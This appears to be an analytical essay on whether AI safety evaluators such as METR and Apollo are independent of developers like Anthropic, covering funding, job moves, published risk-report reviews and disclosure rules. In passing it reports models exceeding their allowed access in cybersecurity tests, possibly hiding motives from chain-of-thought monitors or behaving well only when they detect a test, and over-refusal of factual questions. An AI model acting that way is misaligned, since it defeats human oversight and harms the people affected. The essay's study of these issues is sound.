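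Still, a fee has some advantages over a favour. Both sides know what it is for, and once the developer has paid, the evaluator owes it nothing. Free tokens have no such end point and may leave the evaluator feeling grateful. Apollo charges fees, which METR does not, but it would have to refuse the tokens for general research that METR accepts if these count as a grant. Under either policy, the developer can still stop cooperating.

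Anthropic's published criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, by which it means that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture fits the independence criterion badly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026, The Next Web) reports that Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's staff to test its newest models and safeguards from inside the company, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

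Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small evaluator might not be. But it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well. Anthropic admitted in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying because neither exists yet. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with money.

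METR comes closer to meeting Anthropic's criteria on money. But people who use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools depend on it operationally in the plainest sense. Anyone working inside the company would, so the criterion makes more sense as a test of whether the evaluator could keep operating if it had to leave.

Concern about payment is older than embedded evaluation. Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reported that in 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outsiders to build tests of advanced AI abilities. Later that year, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warned that private evaluators such as Scale AI have financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and that their evaluations can be biased even when they act in good faith. Maini was affiliated with DatologyAI, a start-up that prepares data for training AI models, so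 critics of commercial evaluation may also have commercial ties.

### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Most of METR's income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator. METR refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. The rule, as METR states it, does not mention people who have invested in those companies.

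SE Gyges focuses on investors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was still a team there. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges presents these links as facts, with references, and then infers that Coefficient Giving probably gave RAND the money on the tacit understanding that it would reach METR, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

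Even if the inference is right, the money would sway METR only if its staff expected the donor to punish an unwelcome finding. An investor might dislike a report that lowered the value of their shares, but people who donate to make AI safer might be at least as annoyed by a lenient one. METR also has many other supporters. The $10 million is about a seventh of the commitments it raised during those six months of 2026, though the two sums may not cover the same period.

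A less direct influence seems more plausible. If rich investors in Anthropic donate part of their earnings from it to AI safety, the whole field will have more money when the company does well. This would give evaluators a common interest in Anthropic's success, even if no donor said anything to them. It would affect evaluators who have never taken a grant from these donors but hope to, and returning a particular donation would not remove it.

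### Job moves

People move between developers and evaluators. A job offer can influence an evaluator much more than free tokens can, because the evaluator benefits personally.

The clearest case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of those eleven weeks. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist question on whether any evaluator was also working for the developer.

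METR's work on the assessment was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time staff, so if this person worked on it full time throughout, they did around 40 per cent of it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an offer that included shares could have been worth far more than the salary. However, METR disclosed the talks, and colleagues with no job in prospect worked on the same report. Bak-Coleman uses the case to show a gap in the checklist, not to prove that the talks changed the findings.

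METR's test for a conflict of interest is whether full disclosure would reduce a reasonable outsider's trust. Here it probably would, at least for the parts this person wrote. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest, so disclosing the job talks was consistent with its policy. Apollo would have taken the person off the evaluation if its rules count a prospective job as a financial interest.

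Moves from developers to evaluators are harder to interpret. Tom Cunningham, who contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, had recently left OpenAI, and the AEF-1 checklist missed this. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the danger of AI being used to persuade people, and OpenAI's GPT-4o system card lists him as a contributor. He later co-wrote a report for Transluce that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models behave on mental health. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

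A former employee may be loyal to old colleagues or may have left because of a quarrel, so it is hard to say which way the bias would go. The self-review threat that accountants worry about seems mild in Hewitt's case, because persuasion and mental health are different subjects. He would have had more reason to be defensive if he had evaluated the model's ability to persuade.

Evaluators also have good reason to hire people from developers, because they know how companies train and test models and where problems tend to arise. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how evaluations can go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well only during training. Few people outside the companies have hands-on experience with the newest models. An evaluator that employed nobody who had worked at a developer or might later join one would be more independent but might miss more problems.

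Pay can reduce the temptation to leave. SE Gyges describes METR's staff as drawing "non-profit salaries", but METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". However, base salaries exclude shares, which can be worth much more than salary to early employees of a successful company.

### Shared offices and friendships

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works at Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges quotes the disclosure and credits METR with candour, but argues that if METR's staff had to be as independent as accountants, METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic.

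That conclusion goes further than the disclosure, which covers "some" staff and several companies but does not specify who is close to whom or whether those people work on assessments. The sensible response to a close relationship depends on such details. For example, METR could keep a close friend of an Anthropic manager off the Anthropic team and still have other people to assign to it.

Friendships with developers' staff could influence evaluators more than money does. It is unpleasant to tell a friend that their safety work is inadequate, and evaluators who eat lunch with a company's staff can easily hear its side of a dispute before anyone else's. Those lunches may also help evaluators learn about problems that no company would put in an official document.

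METR's small size limits how widely it can spread its staff. It has about 35 employees, according to press reports cited by SE Gyges. Its website lists 25 technical staff, and METR has sent six people to Anthropic alone, so Gyges is too pessimistic in doubting that more than a few people there work on evaluations. But Anthropic employs thousands, so six visitors can inspect only a small part of what it does and will often rely on their hosts to tell them where to look.

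Gyges's objection to the comparison with banking is stronger. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024), METR disclaimed the title of auditor and said it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". That disclaimer describes METR's earlier pilots, not its present work at Anthropic, but Amodei's comparison still attributes to METR a power it doesn't have. Gyges also suspects that Anthropic proposed METR to avoid real oversight. This is speculation about motive, and the fact that Anthropic has let in several other evaluators counts somewhat against it.

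Outsiders can't be sure they know about every tie. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its staff sort information, including information about funding and relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality. Such secrecy may be necessary, because a developer could reveal its plans while negotiating access, but it means readers have to trust METR to recognise which of its private ties are conflicts it should disclose.

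### A rival's money

An evaluator's dependence on one developer might also affect its judgement of another. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that readers cannot tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and it is not clear that Anthropic still holds its stake.

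If Goodfire evaluated OpenAI, the worry would be that Anthropic's investment in Goodfire made it too harsh, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could gain from a damaging report. The same worry arose with accounting firms that reviewed their competitors. The Bayes' rule example assumed that a tie could only produce praise, which would not be true of a rival's investment. But Goodfire might equally go easy on OpenAI in the hope of further work.

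Goodfire has announced its investors publicly, so OpenAI presumably knew who they were when it chose Goodfire. Because OpenAI can look after its own interests, its choice is some reassurance that Goodfire will not treat it unfairly, but no reassurance that Goodfire will not be too lenient. Medicine offers a possible compromise. Bak-Coleman notes that the two main American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a treatment, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

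### Telling dependence from logrolling

If a hypothetical evaluator, Alder, keeps quiet about mistakes in another evaluator Birch's lenient assessment of a developer, Alder may be repaying Birch's past compliments or hoping that the developer will give it access next year. An outsider couldn't tell which from the silence alone, and would have to compare cases where only one motive is present.

| What to compare | If evaluators depend on developers | If evaluators trade praise |
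|---|---|---|
| Assessments of developers that grant private access, and of those whose models anyone can download | Kinder to developers that grant access | No difference |
| An evaluator's work before and after it gains guaranteed access | Harsher afterwards | No change |
| Comments on colleagues who have praised the evaluator, and on those who have not | No difference | Kinder to those who have |
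| Comments on a friendly colleague's assessment of a developer that neither of them needs | Frank | Still polite |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of self-interest. Developers that give evaluators access may be more careful than those that don't, in which case they would deserve more favorable assessments. Evaluators may praise each other because they agree on what good work looks like. Self-interest and sincere agreement could also both play a part.

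The small number of assessments is a bigger obstacle. If evaluators without ties to developers found a serious fault in 50 per cent of assessments and dependent evaluators in only 30 per cent, the effect would be large. A researcher would still need about 93 assessments of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance. METR has recently listed about ten assessments a year.

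An experiment could be quicker. A researcher could write a safety argument with known flaws and give it to evaluators with and without ties to a particular developer, putting that developer's name on half the copies. If only the tied evaluators were more lenient when they saw the name, dependence would be the likely cause. The researcher could then repeat the test with a flawed assessment, using the name of a colleague who had praised some of the evaluators. Evaluators might behave better in an experiment than in a real dispute, but the results would at least separate dependence on a developer from the wish to return praise, which a researcher cannot do by reading published compliments.

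## Whether published assessments go easy on developers

The third premise of the argument against mutual praise is that evaluators' leniency towards one another carries over to developers. This can be true only if evaluators are lenient with developers, and their published verdicts give some evidence of whether they are. The best series of verdicts comes from METR, which reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time, Anthropic had argued that some route to catastrophe was unlikely. METR said whether it agreed and separately assessed Anthropic's evidence.

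| Review | Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | METR's opinion of Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Yes | Mostly adequate, overconfident in places |
| March 2026 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Yes | Several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Yes | Inadequate |
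| October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models is low | Yes, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" for confidence |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Yes, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold | Public wording could have told readers more |

METR accepted the conclusion every time, while its opinion of the evidence fell sharply over the first year.

### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

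*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, for instance by planting a weakness in safety code. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Coefficient Giving, was a co-author.

METR spent about ten weeks on its review. Models like Opus 4 work through problems in written notes, called a chain of thought, which monitors can read. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on a complex task. METR's main objection, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was that the model might have learned never to mention a bad motive, and might recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing. Anthropic's reassuring test results would then be weaker evidence. METR thought this unlikely in a model of such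 limited ability.

METR also got Anthropic to correct a factual claim. A model that is penalized in training for what it writes in its notes may learn to write more innocent ones, so METR asked whether this had happened. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the notes was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but managed only one interview before publishing.

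An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's points. The changes improved the risk report, but anyone counting the published criticisms would conclude that METR had found about half as many problems in Anthropic's first draft as it had.

Anthropic's redactions were small and mostly concerned how it trains its models. METR saw the full text and thought the redactions were justified. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, and Anthropic added some details. Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

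### A stronger model and a harsher review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, was noticeably harsher than METR's October 2025 review. METR rates the reasoning behind each of Anthropic's main claims, and it found significant problems with 8 of 15 claims in March 2026, up from 3 of 16 in October. It was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

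A change in procedure may explain some of the increase. In 2025 METR rated a report that Anthropic had already corrected. METR (2026) explains that this time it published one review of the report dated 11 February and another of a revised version from 3 March, so readers could see the original faults.

METR's two major objections were that Opus 4.6 might behave well because it could tell it was being tested, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

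Anthropic redacted five passages. METR thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and little benefit for the public, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them.

METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record was less reassuring than it seemed. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that was connected to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found this only in August, when it was assembling material for METR and came across transcripts that its first search had missed. METR's remark about public use was still accurate, and in March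 Anthropic apparently did not know about the incident. But a clean record partly reflects how hard people have looked, and METR's request for material made Anthropic look harder.

### The right answer with inadequate evidence

In May, METR reviewed part of a separate document, Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. For that part, on the danger of AI automating research and development, Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that it had found in its own research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

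METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field. An updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make but kept the central criticism.

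A journalist could have accurately reported either that METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion or that it rejected Anthropic's argument. Whether METR was lenient depends heavily on which of these counts as its verdict.

### "Far from adequate"

By the next review, Anthropic itself had become less optimistic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer does not want) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported the new rating with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout their behaviour.

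METR's most severe opinion of Anthropic's evidence appears in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

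METR's reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, outsiders would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and had no way to know it.

The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's publication review, which counts in Anthropic's favour. An unused veto can still affect a first draft, though a phrase like "far from adequate" shows little sign of that.

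METR's reliance on the models' limited capabilities deserves some scrutiny. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's August report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed other evidence to reach that conclusion, including a small amount from Anthropic. As models become too capable for METR's tests to measure, METR will have to rely more on what developers tell it.

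Severe criticism can also become milder when other people repeat it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), headed its section on the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". That is a fair summary, but "questions" is a gentle word for what METR wrote, and many people will see only a summary.

### What Anthropic removed in November

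On 5 November, METR published its eleven-week assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a review of what Anthropic had written on the subject in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

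*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared Anthropic's public and private wording. In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A lenient reviewer could easily have accepted "less than two", since it was technically correct.

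The longer assessment is much harder for outsiders to judge. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. That is a reasonable aim for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial position. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

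METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have the most to gain from seeing evidence when it is ambiguous. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. Readers who trust METR will probably do the same, but those who suspect it is too close to Anthropic have no way to check.

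Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, had described this problem in a personal post, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can evaluate the evaluators, which would make it much harder for companies to get away with "overly-friendly evaluators". Her example was METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. She thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the events about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment could not interpret its findings that well.

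It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. The assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding alarmed people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may have appealed to investors, to whom Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they set out to find it.

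### Claims that METR left out

METR has admitted to some softening in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report, published in May 2026, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR disclosed that its need for "strong working relationships with companies" had affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

Companies could withdraw unannounced at any point before they approved the release of their private information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

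METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and it tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". METR nonetheless wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations."

Careful writers leave out claims that are weak and beside the point, but METR may have been stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones. Its disclosure mentions only the unflattering kind. If, for example, it considered ten borderline claims of each kind and dropped only the unflattering ones, the report would be too favorable to the developer even if every remaining sentence were true.

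Avoiding comparisons may harm the public more. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first needs to know which is the most careless, and American regulators used the accountants' old peer reviews for this purpose. A company that came out badly would also resent the comparison more than any other finding. METR's caution is understandable, since it hoped to repeat the exercise later in 2026 and needed the companies to agree.

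METR was more independent than before in one respect, because the companies had no right to approve the report itself. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. Still, a commenter on METR's post made the fair point that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

This admission, which METR volunteered, is the best evidence that an AI evaluator has gone easy on developers. METR attributed the leniency to its relationships with companies and did not mention other evaluators. The admission therefore supports the view that dependence on developers causes leniency, but does not support the idea that leniency spreads through mutual praise.

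### Apollo declines to judge

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card. Apollo received one early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment. But the model frequently remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo did not think its good behaviour was worth much as evidence. Apollo believed it would need substantial further experiments to learn more.

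An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have reported the clean result with a caveat. Apollo instead gave up the chance to have its verdict printed in a major model's system card. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing the reason, because readers would have learned nothing from Apollo's absence alone.

However, refusing to judge is gentler than criticism, and people can misread it. Some readers took Apollo's refusal as a sign that Anthropic's models were becoming more aware of tests. By Anthropic's own measure, Opus 4.6 less often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than Opus 4.5 did. Apollo does not seem to have tested Opus 4.5, so there was no outside figure for comparison.

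METR raised the same problem with the same model in March, as one of its two major objections, and still agreed that the risk was very low. The two positions are compatible because Apollo was trying to find out whether the model had bad intentions, whereas METR was judging the overall risk and could take the model's capabilities into account. Even so, Apollo's refusal shows that an evaluator with serious doubts doesn't have to agree or disagree.

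Evaluators could resolve such differences more easily if they could talk freely. During its 2025 review, METR talked with Apollo about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4, but only after getting permission. When evaluators need a developer's permission to talk, they may fail to correct each other's mistakes even if neither is being polite.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

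The closest AI equivalent to a pair of reciprocal book blurbs is an exchange of evaluations between two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published the results on the same day in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including some about drugs and terrorist attacks. It also found that most of the models it tested, including its own, tended to flatter users. But it judged OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models.

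OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were worse than its own o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI thought the refusals showed some awareness of uncertainty but made the models less useful. It praised the models for sticking to their original instructions when users tried to override them.

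Anthropic and OpenAI complimented each other, but both also published specific and embarrassing criticisms of each other. Competition may have helped, since each had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's products. If so, Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is more believable than praise from a friend would be.

The arrangement also avoided some of the problems that economists found on eBay. Because the companies published simultaneously, neither could wait for the other's public verdict and respond with matching praise or criticism, although they could have discussed their findings beforehand. And because the models were already public, outsiders could try similar tests. The exercise shows that two organisations can assess each other without exchanging only praise, but it can't show how third-party evaluators treat developers, who have much more power over them than OpenAI and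 Anthropic have over each other.

### How to tell softening from honest agreement

METR's record is hard to reconcile with outright capture, in which an evaluator writes whatever the developer wants. METR called the evidence in one report inadequate and in another far from adequate, and criticism from an evaluator with ties to the company is, if anything, more believable. Mild softening is much harder to rule out, because an evaluator could report every fault accurately and still give a kinder overall verdict than the faults justify.

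METR's five agreements are weak evidence either way. If the risk really was low each time, and an honest reviewer would agree with a true claim of this kind 90 per cent of the time, the honest reviewer would agree five times in a row with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A reviewer who always agreed would be certain to do so. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should therefore be only about 63 per cent confident that METR always agrees (1 / 1.59). Even that is too high, because the reviews overlap (two concern Opus 4.6, for example) and so are not five separate tests.

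The gap between METR's criticisms and its verdicts resembles what the SEC staff complained about in the accounting firms' peer reviews. But METR puts its criticisms in its summaries and explains why it agrees anyway. Its reasons have usually come from outside Anthropic's argument, such as a model's limited abilities or its record in public use. These reasons are legitimate, though they will get weaker as models become more capable.

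The vague verdicts also leave room for softening. Two people could both call the chance of a catastrophe low even if one puts it at one in a thousand and the other at one in fifty. In October 2025, METR described the same sabotage risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. When Anthropic moved its own rating from "very low" to "low" the following August, most press coverage led with the change.

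The most direct test would be to give the same unredacted evidence to reviewers with no ties to Anthropic, such as aviation or nuclear safety engineers working with university AI researchers. They would write down their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. METR did not have this protection in 2025, because Anthropic sent it a draft of the company's internal review near the start of its work. If the new reviewers found the same faults as METR but concluded that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be low, METR's verdicts would look lenient. If they found faults that METR had missed, METR might have lacked expertise or access. The new reviewers might also be harsher only because they knew less about AI and were being cautious.

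An easier test would need only published documents. A researcher could remove the verdicts and names from METR's lists of criticisms and ask qualified readers what overall conclusion they would expect. The readers would also need METR's outside evidence, since it might justify a milder verdict than the criticisms alone. If they still consistently expected a worse conclusion than METR gave, that would suggest METR had softened its verdicts.

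In nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a cybersecurity exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report on the institute's website. Comparing the two assessments could show whether Anthropic was more lenient towards its own model. But the institute also has a stake in the incident, because it ran the test and deliberately switched on internet access.

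## Rules that could keep praise and judgement apart

The last premise of the argument against mutual praise is that readers do not discount praise from people with ties to those they praise. If readers always discounted it by the right amount, evaluators would only have to disclose their ties. Several experiments have tested how people react to such disclosures, with discouraging results.

### How people react to a disclosed conflict

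Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of six jars of coins. The students saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who had examined the jars up close suggested values to them. Some advisers earned more if the student's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. In one group, the students knew their adviser wanted a high guess.

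| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guesses, without the guesser knowing | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guesses, and the guesser knew | about $24 | about $18 |

The warning made guessers more sceptical, but it also made advisers exaggerate more. Advisers who disclosed a conflict gave estimates about $8 higher than advisers with no conflict, and guesses were about $4 higher, so guessers corrected for only about half of the exaggeration. They earned less than guessers who had no warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a 2011 follow-up by the same authors, found that advisers exaggerated partly because they felt freer to do so once they had warned the listener.

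Other research has found less harm from disclosure, including *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013). Disclosure also seems less likely to make AI evaluators exaggerate, because they have reputations to lose, unlike a student advising a stranger about coins. The guessers' half-correction may be more typical. In the Bayes' rule example, praise from a tied reviewer should leave a reader 69 per cent confident that a safety report is sound, compared with 82 per cent for praise from an untied one. A reader who made half the necessary correction would be about 75 per cent confident.

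Experts do not reliably do better. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American physicians, and 269 responded. Naming a drug company as the funder, rather than the National Institutes of Health, roughly halved the odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe the drug. But the physicians marked down rigorous company-funded trials about as much as poor ones. A careful evaluator who discloses a tie could likewise lose as much credibility as a careless one.

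Scientific reviewers may have made the opposite mistake, giving conflicts of interest too little weight. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a journal of emergency medicine and told a random half of the reviewers about the authors' conflicts. Those reviewers gave papers an average of 2.74 out of 5, and the others gave 2.70, so the information made essentially no difference. Perhaps the conflicts had not damaged the papers, in which case the reviewers were right to ignore them. But an evaluator reading a colleague's report is in much the same position, and it would be optimistic to assume that evaluators adjust for ties automatically.

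Disclosure may do more good before anyone writes a report. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it. This doesn't always work. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic still worked on the assessment, and METR disclosed the talks.

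Readers also can't adjust for ties they never hear about. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access. The paper proposes a standard summary that covers these points, which would help with formal reports. But evaluators also praise each other in interviews and on social media, where they rarely list their conflicts.

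### What AEF-1 requires

Besides its conditions on access and resources, the 19-page AEF-1 has several rules that bear directly on independence:

- The developer, which AEF-1 calls the "system provider", must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Anyone who owns shares in the company under evaluation, or has an immediate family member who does, should stay off the evaluation, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise the rule.
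- The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it.
- The evaluator must state whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".
- The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
- The evaluator must control the scope and methods of its work and how it presents the results.

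The rule on shares is the strongest because it removes the person with the conflict. Most of the other rules on conflicts only give readers information and rely on them to adjust for the conflict correctly.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover its costs and does other engagements for free, and it discloses which arrangement applied in each public report. A developer can ask SecureBio to redact confidential business information, but not to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context.

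SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some of its test questions entirely private. It regularly compares models' scores on these questions with their scores on the rest. If a model scored much higher on the rest, that would suggest it had seen those questions in training. This comparison protects the results even if SecureBio's staff are on friendly terms with the developer, because they don't have to decide whether to trust the developer.

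### Bak-Coleman's objections

In his post of 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman tests AEF-1 with a story in which the storybook dolls Raggedy Ann and Raggedy Andy start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives his shares to Ann, leaves, and founds an evaluator that their father's charity helps to fund. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace the ones he gave up. Andy writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

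Andy would still break AEF-1 by saying nothing, because a job offer from the company is plainly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. But the general rule lets him decide what is relevant. A specific question is harder to evade, since he would have to lie to answer "no".

Bak-Coleman's objection about employment is the easiest to accept. The word "simultaneously" leaves out an evaluator who left the developer last month or has an offer from it. The forum could fix this by asking about jobs and consulting work in the past four years, the period that *PNAS* uses, and about any current job negotiations. Evaluators could still hire people from developers, so they wouldn't lose expertise.

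He also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. He reads the rule correctly, but his example, Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum has since taken a stricter position in its letter on embedded evaluators, where it opposes ownership or governance by any of the leading AI companies. Adding the same wording to AEF-1 would close the gap for other evaluators too.

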